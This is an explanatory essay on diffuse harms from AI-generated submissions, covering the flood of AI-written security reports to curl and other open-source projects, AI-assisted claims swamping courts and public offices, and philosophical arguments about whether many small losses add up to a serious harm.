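# Counting small harms spread over many people in AI regulation

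## What a diffuse harm is and why victims seldom act on it

A diffuse harm is small for each victim but affects so many people that the total may be large. Spam email is a familiar example. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added new ones, because a program that writes fluent text on request lets one person send far more than the recipients can read. Courts and regulators mostly look for a serious loss to a particular person, so whether they count a diffuse harm depends on which losses they add up and across which people.

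Someone might ask a chatbot to find a security flaw in a piece of free software and paste the answer into the project's reporting form, which takes a minute. The volunteer who gets the report might then spend 45 minutes reading it, finding the code it refers to, trying to reproduce the flaw and concluding that there is none. That figure is modest. At curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, each report occupied three or four people for thirty minutes to three hours each, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The volunteer's 45 minutes are the checking cost, meaning the time and money a recipient spends to find out whether a submission is worth anything.

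Suppose 2,000 people each send ten such reports in a year, spread evenly over 5,000 projects. Each project gets four reports and loses three hours. Each sender spends ten minutes and takes up seven and a half hours of other people's time. No project loses enough to make a letter of complaint worthwhile, but together they lose 15,000 hours of skilled work, which is more than eight years of full-time labour for one person working 1,800 hours a year.

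### What the total includes, and who pays it

The aggregate harm is the sum of all victims' losses, including any that appear only at scale. The 15,000 hours are the easy part to count. Suppose a volunteer has three hours a week for the project and each report takes 45 minutes to check. The volunteer can keep up with four reports a week, but if five arrive, the queue grows by one every week. After a year 52 reports are waiting, and a genuine report that arrives then goes unread for thirteen weeks if the volunteer works through them in order. The fifth weekly report takes no longer to check than the others, and it causes a delay only because the other four already fill the volunteer's time.

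Volunteers can also leave. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of academic peer review, assumes that reviewers offer their time according to how much good they expect it to do compared with other uses of it. If that is roughly right, fewer reviewers volunteer when a smaller share of submissions is worthwhile, so the capacity to check papers shrinks just as submissions increase.

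The sender in the example bears none of this harm. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, notes that these side effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large. A diffuse harm is tiny for each victim but large for all of them together. But a factory that poisons one neighbour's well creates an externality that is not diffuse, and a bank that overcharges each of its million customers by a dollar does diffuse harm that is not an externality, because the customers are party to the transaction.

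AI companies have the same gap in their incentives as the sender. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, observes that organisations building AI systems do not bear the diffuse societal harms that result, and so have little reason to install adequate safeguards. Kolt's main concern is the "black swan", a rare catastrophe, which is easy to confuse with diffuse harm because both are societal in scale. The two can even have the same expected size. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing 15 million hours is an expected loss of 15,000 hours a year, the same as the loss from the bug reports. But the bug reports arrive every week and somebody could count them, whereas the catastrophe leaves no record until it happens, and estimates of its likelihood depend on models and argument. A safety rule written to stop the catastrophe may do nothing about the bug reports.

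If the harm were concentrated and one company lost all 15,000 hours, that would equal about a year's work by eight employees. The company would notice, find out why, and call its lawyers.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts AI harms by whose interest is set back. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as someone whom a biased facial recognition system wrongly identifies. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, here all the people of colour whom the system scans. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone shares, including people the system never scans. In this example, the shared interest is in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

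In the bug-report example, the three hours one volunteer loses are an individual harm, and the 15,000 hours lost in total are a collective harm. The societal harm would be something like the decline of an open channel through which any stranger can warn a project about a real flaw. Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond the sum of individual interests. This is contestable in the bug-report example, because a delayed security fix hurts particular users, whose losses could in principle be added up. But Smuha's claim seems right for interests such as trust in the courts or the integrity of an election, where it is much harder to see what one would add up.

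Smuha's definition also requires the setback to be *wrongful*, a condition that harms from generated text do not always meet. Stenberg thought many of the people sending false reports to curl sincerely believed they were helping. The condition is even harder to apply in public services, since a person who uses a chatbot to claim a benefit may be fully entitled to it. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, say that higher demand is not harmful in itself, and that the harm begins when an agency cannot meet it. So a diffuse harm, as the term is used here, need not involve a wrongdoer.

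### Cheap to write, slow to check

Before chatbots, the labour of writing limited how much people sent, and institutions came to rely on that limit although nobody had designed it as a filter. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that a polished academic manuscript used to signal months of effort and reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, but that neither length nor competent prose separates good work from bad now that both are available on demand.

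The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Schmitz and colleagues rely on a standard model in which people submit a request when the benefit they expect exceeds the cost of submitting. If a report has a chance $p$ of earning a reward $B$ and costs $c$ to prepare, a self-interested sender submits when

$$pB > c.$$

If the reward is $500 and the sender's time is worth $30 an hour, a report that takes eight hours to research and write costs $240, so it pays to send it only if the chance of success is above 48%. A report that takes a minute costs 50 cents, so it pays to send it at any chance above one in a thousand. The sender's calculation leaves out the volunteer's 45 minutes, worth $22.50 at the same rate. If every report had only a one-in-a-thousand chance, a project would spend $22,500 of volunteers' time to find one worth having. The average report will be better than that, and few senders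 do this calculation, but quicker reports clearly raise the amount of volunteer time spent per useful report.

The effort of preparing a submission used to hold numbers down, and there is evidence well outside software that this filter has weakened. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has collected fifty kinds of submission, from grant proposals to insurance claims, where AI has cut that effort (Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*). At one cybersecurity firm, the time needed to draft a sales email fell from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. His collection also includes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing site, where AI use raised an applicant's rate of callbacks by about half. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work history instead.

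In October 2025, Saffron, a steward of the Discourse forum software, wrote in *your vibe coded slop pr is not welcome* that AI tools had made code easy to generate but not easy to review. AI tools now do a good deal of checking. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. AI increasingly checks at scale whether a paper meets a stated standard, such as whether its code runs and its numbers agree. Judging whether the result matters, and taking responsibility for that judgment, still requires scarce expert attention. Even the first kind of check can fail when the checker sees only the text. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment at a journal founded by AI agents, in which text-only referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

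Better AI writing doesn't remove the work of checking, either. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that false reports to curl had practically stopped by spring 2026, but a larger volume of mostly accurate ones replaced them, hundreds of lines long, which people still have to verify. Those reports improve the software, so checking them is more like necessary effort than pure waste, but the work still falls on the same few volunteers. Kostakos expects that AI will eventually both write the papers and review them. If that happens, people will have less checking to do, though someone will have to decide how far to trust the AI reviewer.

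When reviewers cannot spend more time checking, the quality of their checking falls. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) offers a rule of thumb: if each researcher produces $k$ times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the checking time per manuscript falls to about $1/k$. If output quadruples, a manuscript that would have had eight hours of review gets two. Reviewers lose no time, so the harm falls on readers, who get less carefully checked papers and have no way to tell.

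### Why the victims stay silent

If 5,000 projects lose 15,000 hours a year between them, they probably won't act together to stop it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He showed that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is, unless their group is small or something forces them to act or separately rewards them for it. This contradicted the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it because each of them would gain.

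Suppose that by spending 20 hours gathering evidence and writing letters, one maintainer could get the platform that hosts the reports to filter them. The filter would save all the projects together 15,000 hours a year, but this maintainer only three. If an action takes $C$ hours of work and saves a group of $n$ equal members $G$ hours in total, a member has a reason to act alone only when $G/n > C$. If only two projects shared the loss, either would have a reason to act. With 5,000, no maintainer does, and each would benefit from the filter anyway if somebody else did the work. David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* reprints. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

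Olson adds a second, more psychological reason in a footnote, which is that losses and gains influence people only above a certain threshold. A person whose hand is in a tightening vise feels pain and pulls it free, but the slight pressure of a handshake provokes no reaction. A victim who has lost 45 minutes may therefore never calculate whether to act.

Olson assumed self-interest and thought his theory not particularly useful for philanthropic groups. A strict reading of it, which the political scientist Ostrom reports came to be known as the "zero contribution thesis", would rule out free software, a public good that many people produce without pay. So some victims do speak up, and Olson's work suggests which ones. *Collective action* (2008), his entry in an economics dictionary, describes how the member with the most at stake may find it worthwhile to act alone while the others benefit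 without contributing. Complaints will then come mainly from the largest and best-known victims, and an official who judges a diffuse harm by the complaints received will underestimate it.

Smuha finds the same reluctance in people who might go to court, and uses the term "threshold problem" for a harm that its victim thinks is too small to be worth the cost of a challenge. Lawyers call a valid case a negative-value claim when it would cost more to bring than the claimant could win.

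Many victims also do not know what has happened to them. A volunteer who handles reports alone sees one odd report and does not see the other 19,999. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, in remarks published by the software analyst firm RedMonk, worried that maintainers who have not heard that AI-generated reports are common may waste a great deal of time before they recognise one. People further from the source cannot see the cause at all. Someone who waits three extra months for a decision on a benefit knows only that the office is slow. Smuha calls this the "knowledge gap problem": people often fail to notice the harm, and those who do struggle to prove what caused it. Researchers also struggle to establish the cause. Schmitz and colleagues started from 2,288 candidate public services in 12 countries and ended with 84 cases. The most common reason for exclusion was that no official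 or reputable outside source had attributed the surge to AI.

Victims also have nobody obvious to blame. Stenberg found that banning a sender does little because so many others are waiting to take their place. Each of the 2,000 senders in the example caused less than one working day of loss, so stopping any one of them would have changed almost nothing. The company that made the chatbot and the platform that carried the reports also contributed to the harm. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes European Union regulation as focused on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causality. Effects that build up gradually across a population are hard to tie to any one actor or breach of law, and many of them are lawful.

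When victims don't complain and many separate parties cause a harm, it can go uncounted at four points. It may never be measured, so nobody can cite a total. A legal threshold may exclude it as too small. The people harmed may have no right to sue, and the official assessment of a proposed rule may leave the time they lose out of the costs and benefits.

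## What AI-generated submissions have cost volunteers and public offices

Few of the people who deal with AI-generated text publish figures about it. Those who do mostly count the submissions they receive. Some also record how many were any good, and almost nobody records the hours spent handling them. The counts are easy to misread because a long queue can have three different causes. The submissions may be worthless, so checking them wastes time. They may be valid but too numerous for the people who have to act on them. Or they may come from people who were already entitled to something and have only now managed the paperwork, in which case the extra work means the service is reaching people it used to miss.

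### curl: from false reports to real ones

The fullest record comes from curl, because Daniel Stenberg writes about its workload almost every week. In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers shared the work, and a single report could take from hours to several days to assess.

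In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. It worked well for years, and Stenberg counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for more than $100,000 in rewards. But he estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. Twenty more reports arrived in the first weeks of January 2026, seven of them within sixteen hours. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) reported that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg closed the bounty at the end of that month to remove the incentive for careless reports.

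Reports to curl kept coming after it ended its bounty, even though a purely self-interested sender has no reason to submit without a reward, and the reports got better. The project left HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, in February and returned in March. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that new reports had since come in at about twice the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16% of them described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. Almost all showed signs of AI use. Curl's experience cannot show whether ending the bounty improved the reports, because AI models were improving over the same period and the reporting channel changed twice.

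In 2025, the maintainers received three or four reports a week, fewer than one in twenty of them valid, so they found less than one real vulnerability every five or six weeks. In April 2026, they received about seven a week, 15% of them valid, so they found about one a week. They now read six or seven reports for each vulnerability instead of more than twenty. But they had twice as many reports to read, and a valid report takes more work than a false one. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work that follows once a claim holds up: judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code, writing a public advisory and corresponding with the person who found it. Slides for Stenberg's October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), add that better reports also take longer to assess, though the fix is usually quick.

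curl received eighteen reports on a public holiday in May, as many as in two months in 2024, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of May 18, 2026. By the end of the month it was averaging more than one a day, and Stenberg, who normally works about fifty hours a week, was working longer than he ever had. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In July the project accepted no vulnerability reports so that the maintainers could rest, and it delayed its next release by two weeks, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The surge continued after the break, with about ten reports a day for several days running in late October, according to his *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026.

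The maintainers then began to pass some of the burden on to others. Since October 26, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity has had to report it in public, where outsiders can help assess it. According to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before it is fixed. During the July closure, a genuine flaw found on the first of the month had to wait until August. Curl runs on billions of devices, and each of its users now bears a little extra risk, a second diffuse harm that follows from the first.

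Some valid reports have little value. Stenberg describes AI models that try odd combinations of curl's options, in sequences nobody would use in practice, until something unexpected happens. The maintainers cannot simply dismiss these reports. Known vulnerabilities are listed in a public catalogue called CVE, and if curl refuses to issue an entry for a real flaw, the finder can appeal and somebody else will issue it. Stenberg gives two more reasons in *ignore the slop*: some maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases, and the project's reputation depends on fixing what people find.

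Other reports have improved the software. Before the bounty closed, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news site quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In autumn 2026 the AI company Anthropic found a high-severity vulnerability, a grade that curl had last published in October 2023. Stenberg then let Anthropic scan the whole code base, which produced 45 findings. According to his *Daniel's week* email of November 14, 2026, the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and regarded almost all the rest as ordinary bugs. Another 25 findings arrived in the first week of December, and the team postponed them until after a release. In 2026 curl will have merged code from more people than in any earlier year, many of them first-time contributors. In his *Daniel's week* email of December 5, 2026, Stenberg attributes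 part of the increase to AI giving them help and confidence. Each contribution still needs a human reviewer.

How long this lasts depends on how many old bugs remain. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, wrote in reply to *High-Quality Chaos* that projects were clearing a backlog, including bugs more than ten years old, and could expect fewer reports afterwards. In October, however, Stenberg expected no decrease for several months, citing the almost endless ways of combining curl's features. Both could be right if serious flaws run out and trivial ones do not, but maintainers would then keep working for less and less benefit.

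### Other volunteers

When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Git, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people with a problem are more likely to answer such a question. The replies still make it unlikely that curl is an isolated case.

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to get roughly two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, whereas some projects now receive hundreds at one time. He also said that if a report takes a maintainer "two to eight hours of unbudgeted, unallocated time", it becomes a burden. His range is an informed supposition, not a measurement. At that rate, a hundred reports would take 200 to 800 hours, or five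 to twenty weeks of full-time work. Robinson added that many senders can no longer answer follow-up questions about the flaws they report. The maintainer now has to do all the checking, part of which the sender used to do.

Worthless reports have not disappeared everywhere. ITPro also reported that Google paused its bounty for open-source software because of a sharp rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google was still paying for reports, while curl had stopped. This fits the idea that payment attracts worthless reports, though two programmes are too few to prove it.

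The computer scientist Donald Knuth has for decades paid readers a small reward for each error they find in his books. In November 2026 Newsroom America reported that he had temporarily stopped accepting error reports, because large language models let readers produce them faster than he can check them. According to the column that article draws on, AI finds a great many mistakes. If so, Knuth's problem is more like curl's in 2026, when most reports were worth reading, than curl's in 2025.

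The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, recently capped the number of submissions from any one person. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, connects the cap with a debate about low-quality papers that AI makes easy to produce. Such a cap applies regardless of a paper's quality, so it restricts careful, prolific authors as well as careless ones.

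Volunteers who run online communities face a different task. They must decide whether a person wrote a text at all. Sarah Gilbert studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where people with expertise answer history questions at length. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026), she writes that moderators used to judge only expertise and now also have to judge whether the writer is human. They make mistakes in both directions. Gilbert's team has banned real people it took for bots, and users accuse one another. In one case they accused a famous historian who had long taken part in the forum. The accused are often people who learned English as a second language or people with disabilities, and some of them leave. The checking therefore harms honest contributors, who would not appear in any count of bad submissions.

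Gilbert cites estimates that AI wrote about 5% of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and attributes the lower figure to the volunteers who look after those two sites. That may well be right, but a low percentage is poor evidence that their workload is light. The 5% probably excludes text that Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's moderators have already deleted, so the more AI text they remove, the smaller the problem looks.

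### How researchers found 84 overloaded public services

Unlike volunteers, public offices are often legally obliged to answer whatever arrives. The broadest evidence about these offices comes from Schmitz and colleagues, who in August 2026 introduced the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI tools and strains a public service. They count chatbots as AI tools, and in nearly all their cases a person has a chatbot write the text and then submits it by hand.

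The study covered 12 countries, from Estonia to Brazil, and the same 13 areas of government in each, including benefits, courts and requests for official documents. For each combination, a language model with web search proposed services that might be experiencing a surge, producing 2,288 candidates in total. A human reviewer, the paper's first author, removed a few of these. For each remaining service, one model gathered evidence and a second examined the result sceptically, for up to five rounds, before the reviewer made the final decision. Each case needed a plausible way in which AI could make the service easier to use, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement from the office or a reputable outside source that AI was involved.

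The 84 cases that passed come from 11 jurisdictions. Government officials linked the requests to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources such as news outlets or professional journals did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, more than any other area. Schmitz and colleagues found more complex requests in 76 cases and more numerous requests in 50, with both in 42. In 34 cases, then, requests became more complex without becoming more numerous, and an office that tracked its workload only by counting submissions would have missed the change.

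Schmitz and colleagues looked only for services with a surge, so their collection cannot show how common surges are, and they warn that their percentages do not generalise even within the 12 countries. They also cannot say how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly volumes, and some of those were already rising before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A change in the law, a recession or a new online form can also increase demand. The collection probably misses services that use short forms with tick boxes, because officials cannot recognise AI in those as they can in a long and oddly legalistic letter.

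*Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of an article from the technology news site TechCrunch, omits these limits. It reports that volumes in most of the 84 cases held steady until 2022 and then climbed. The collection cannot support that claim because it has volumes for only 25 cases.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI played no part, many offices in different countries and fields must have independently made the same mistake. The argument has some force, but the offices were not entirely independent. Their staff read the same news about AI, and an official with a growing backlog may blame AI because everyone is discussing it. The cases in which officials describe the submissions themselves are more convincing. A letter that cites invented case law or runs to thousands of pages is direct evidence of how somebody wrote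 it.

The damage so far is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for larger budgets, but they think services are unlikely to break down outright, partly because governments can always make applying harder again. Some of the governments they studied have done so by charging fees or limiting access.

### Courts and councils

German social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. According to Schmitz and colleagues, who cite the legal news outlet LTO, caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55% in 2025. The courts themselves attributed most of the rise to AI-generated claims. A court that had been deciding cases as fast as they arrived, and that gained no staff, would end such a year with more than six months' work waiting. Some of the submissions ran to over 4,000 pages.

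A study by Shah and Levy, cited in the same paper, found a "dramatic increase" since 2022 in the share of US federal court cases that people bring without a lawyer, and in the average length of those cases. Shah and Levy could examine the court filings because they are public. Most offices don't make their mail public, so outsiders can seldom study it in the same way.

The British evidence is largely descriptive. Thomas (2026) reported in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints, which adds to the volume and complexity of its work. In the London borough of Lewisham, residents' use of ChatGPT has led to more cases and longer ones, some with stray references to "Federal Criminals", according to Stein (2026) in *Hi, how can I help?*. Because England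 has no federal law, a council officer can be fairly sure that a letter containing that phrase was written with AI, but still has to find out what the resident wants.

The figures are firmer for the Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints against social landlords in England. Its complaints rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to the Ukrainian article. The cause of the increase is unclear, because Parliament tightened the regulation of social landlords in 2023 and the Ombudsman's code on handling complaints became binding on them in 2024. Both changes would have produced more complaints even without chatbots.

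### Claims from people with a right to make them

In most of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, ordinary people were using a service in good faith, though an official who sees the queue grow may assume that the newcomers are wasting the office's time. A few of the cases involve organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States. In Brazil, people have applied for disability benefit with medical certificates forged with AI.

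Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that difficult procedures, often deliberately difficult ones, limit demand for public services, and that governments designed them on the assumption that only a few of the people who could use them would. Budgets also assume that some eligible people will not apply. The British Department for Work and Pensions plans its spending on benefits from the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past, as Schmitz and colleagues note. If chatbots help the remaining people to fill in the form, the department will have to pay benefits that it did not budget for, although those people were already entitled to them.

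There is evidence from before chatbots that easier access brings out real demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%, and a pothole reported through an app is as real as one reported by telephone. At least some claims that people write with AI should also reflect real needs. Chris Schmitz, the lead researcher on agentic flooding, told TechCrunch that he saw the surge as a rare chance to redesign public services.

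A surge of justified claims can in principle be distinguished from a surge of hopeless ones by its success rate. Suppose a court used to decide 1,000 cases a year and claimants won 300 of them. If it now decides 1,550 and claimants win 465, the success rate is still 30%, the new claims are as sound as the old ones, and 165 more people have received what the law owed them. If claimants still win only 300, the extra 550 cases have only delayed the others. Schmitz and colleagues remark that German claimants now contest refusals more often, although there is no evidence that their chance of winning has improved. That is compatible with the first scenario, because more people win when the number of cases rises and the chance of winning stays the same. A falling success rate would count against the new claims. The researchers' template for recording each case has fields for yearly volume, AI's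 role and the government's response, but none for outcomes.

Even justified claims take officials time to decide, so other applicants wait longer. This delay needs a different remedy from the one for junk submissions, because a filter that turned away the new claimants would deny people what they are owed.

### Hours and departures that nobody has counted

None of these cases includes a record of hours. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that one report took between one and a half and twelve hours of the team's time. At seven reports a week, that is about 10 to 84 hours, or between a quarter of a full-time job and two full-time jobs. He wrote in *The pressure* that nobody counts his hours. The nearest thing to a yearly total is a comment under that post, whose writer estimates that checking AI reports for 30 to 90 minutes a day adds up to one to three months of work a year. The arithmetic is sound,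 but it describes one anonymous person's experience.

The gap is wider for public offices. The researchers' template has no field for staff time, and the number of submissions can't be used to estimate it because many of the requests have become longer without becoming more numerous. Nobody has added up the time other applicants spend waiting either, although that may be the larger loss in a court with a six-month backlog.

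There are no counts of volunteers who have quit. The economic model of peer review described earlier predicts that reviewers withdraw when fewer submissions are worth their time, and the accounts from curl suggest that valid reports can exhaust people too. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 16, 2026 mentions that a member of curl's security team had stepped down, and that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library for encrypted connections, will stop working on it in April 2027. Stenberg ties neither departure to AI reports, and volunteers left projects for many reasons before chatbots existed. Showing an effect would require comparing departures from heavily affected projects with departures from similar projects that receive few submissions.

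Harm to the smallest projects is the hardest to count, because a lone maintainer who gives up after too many AI reports is unlikely to publish a count of them first. Axios found that the flood of reports was hitting the most popular projects, which also have the most people to deal with it. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, said that he and others were "just praying" not to become the next target.

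## Whether small harms should be added up

Nobody has counted the hours that volunteers and officials lose to generated text, and even an exact count would not persuade someone who thinks that a million trivial losses are still trivial. Moral philosophers disagree about whether that view is mistaken, and two invented cases help to distinguish their positions. In the first, an automated mailing wastes one minute for each of a million people. The total is about 16,700 hours, more than nine years of full-time work, but nobody loses anything worth mentioning. In the second, one person has a significant loss, because a volunteer who has spent ten years on a small software project gives it up over AI-generated reports and the project closes.

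### Acts that make no noticeable difference

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their routine, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end the day in the same pain, but each torturer can now truthfully claim that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

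If an act cannot be wrong when nobody can notice its effects, these "Harmless Torturers" do nothing wrong, which Parfit finds absurd. The simpler of his two explanations is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of suffering to each of a thousand people, which comes to as much as he used to inflict on one. This works only if a pain can get worse by an amount too small to feel. If it could not, the pain after one turn would be no worse than after none, the pain after two turns no worse than after one, and so on, so a thousand turns would not have hurt anybody. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that "no worse than" carries over from step to step, but then a series of harmless acts can together do terrible harm, and the torturers are still guilty.

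Parfit's other explanation is that each torturer acts wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group whose acts together cause great suffering. Parfit recommends this explanation because fewer people dispute it. Many think that a torturer who acts alone, and adds an imperceptible amount to a pain that has natural causes, does nothing wrong, though Parfit is inclined to disagree.

The choice matters for people who send AI-generated reports. The group explanation covers only someone who knows the facts and expects enough others to do the same. It does not show that a person acts wrongly if they believe a chatbot has found a flaw and do not know that thousands of others are sending similar reports, though the volunteers lose just as many hours.

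Lost time is an easier case than pain because people can notice it. Parfit describes a commuter who saves time by driving instead of taking the bus, but delays a hundred other people by twenty seconds each, or a thousand by two seconds. Either way, the others lose about 33 minutes in total. If the driver saves ten minutes, the group as a whole loses time, and when most people drive, everyone is late every day. Parfit thinks that people overlook such losses because ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm gives somebody good reason to resent it. When a million people each lose a minute, the total loss is great, but none of them has much to resent.

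Parfit also warns against dividing a total equally among everyone who contributed to it. Suppose that four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins them, an equal division would credit that person with saving twenty lives, though they saved nobody. The difference an act makes is what counts, and it may be far from the average. An extra application causes delay only where the staff are already fully occupied, so dividing a year's total delay by the number of applications would misstate the harm that any one of them did.

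### Thresholds and expected harm

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to do without groups. He starts from a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. On most days, one purchase more or less changes nothing. But if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, one customer fewer would have meant one crate fewer. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has one chance in 25 of making a difference, and the difference is 25 chickens. For a crate of $T$ chickens,

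$$\frac{1}{T}\times T = 1,$$

so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed, whatever the size of the crate.

The same reasoning answers the objection that a lost minute makes no real difference. Suppose each of the million people is on the way to a train that runs once an hour. Of every 60 people, 59 catch the same train and wait a minute less on the platform, and one misses the train and arrives an hour late. About 16,700 people then lose an hour each, which adds up to a million minutes, though far fewer people bear the loss.

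The project that closes also has a threshold, the number of reports at which its volunteer quits. Suppose it gets 100 reports in a year and, as far as anyone knows, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 200. For each report, there is then a one-in-200 chance that the volunteer quits but would have stayed without it. If the closure takes 2,000 hours of the volunteer's and users' time, the expected harm of each report is ten hours, on top of the 45 minutes it takes to check.

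These figures depend on what the sender knows. Kagan accepts that a shopper who knows the day's total will be 67 does no harm, since the butcher would order two crates at 66 as well. The philosopher Mark Budolfson goes further, arguing that supply chains contain buffers and that someone who learns about them may be confident that a purchase is nowhere near a threshold. The philosopher Julia Nefsky uses his point against appeals to expected harm, according to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post by Richard Yetter Chappell, who defends such appeals. A volunteer project probably has a small buffer, and outsiders can seldom tell how small. This uncertainty matters less to a regulator who looks at thousands of projects at once, because some of them are likely to be near their limit.

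Kagan also makes the bolder claim that every collective harm has thresholds of this kind, including the harm done by the torturers' machines. A victim would say he is not in pain when his machine is off, and that he is in pain after a thousand turns of the switch. If no two neighbouring settings felt different, his answer could never change along the way. So at least one turn must make a difference that he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it.

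Nefsky objected in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that "in pain" is vague, as "bald" is, so somewhere in the borderline region a victim may change his answer even though the setting feels just like the one before it. His new answer shows where he drew the line, but it doesn't prove that any single turn hurt him. Chappell holds in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. The dispute is still open. *What Is the Point of Helping?* rejects Kagan's approach for Nefsky's reasons, and *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* adds that for some harms there may be no fact about whether a single contribution plays any causal role.

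The dispute hardly matters for the time volunteers spend checking reports, since a volunteer notices the 45 minutes each report takes. It does matter for harms that have no obvious unit, such as a gradual loss of trust on a forum, where no single AI-generated post makes readers noticeably more suspicious.

### Headaches against a life

Adding up many victims' losses and weighing the total against one person's grave loss is more controversial. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends an extreme version, on which some finite number of mild headaches is worse than the death of an innocent person. He derives this from two assumptions. The first is that enough cases of a lesser misfortune are worse than one case of a slightly greater one, so enough headaches are worse than a sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than a broken one, and so on up to severe mutilations, enough of which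 are worse than a death. The second is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to break the chain somewhere or give up transitivity. Someone who breaks it at the top must believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The philosopher Larry Temkin gives up transitivity. He describes a series of very long lives, the first of which contains two years of torture. In each later life the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, until the last contains millions of years with a sore hangnail. Every step seems to make the life worse, yet most people would choose the hangnail over the torture. Norcross replies that nobody can imagine such lives well enough to judge them. Two years of torture in a life of 32 million years take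 up the same share as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. The million lost minutes raise a milder form of this problem, because nine years of work is harder to picture than one minute.

Norcross thinks that most people already accept letting some people die to spare many others a small harm. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many lives in the United States and somewhat inconvenience a great many drivers, yet few people think it is wrong not to impose one. He finds no difference that would justify this trade but not others like it. For example, he doesn't think it is enough that the victims live in a democracy that chose its speed limits, because only about 39% of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections and some of the victims are children.

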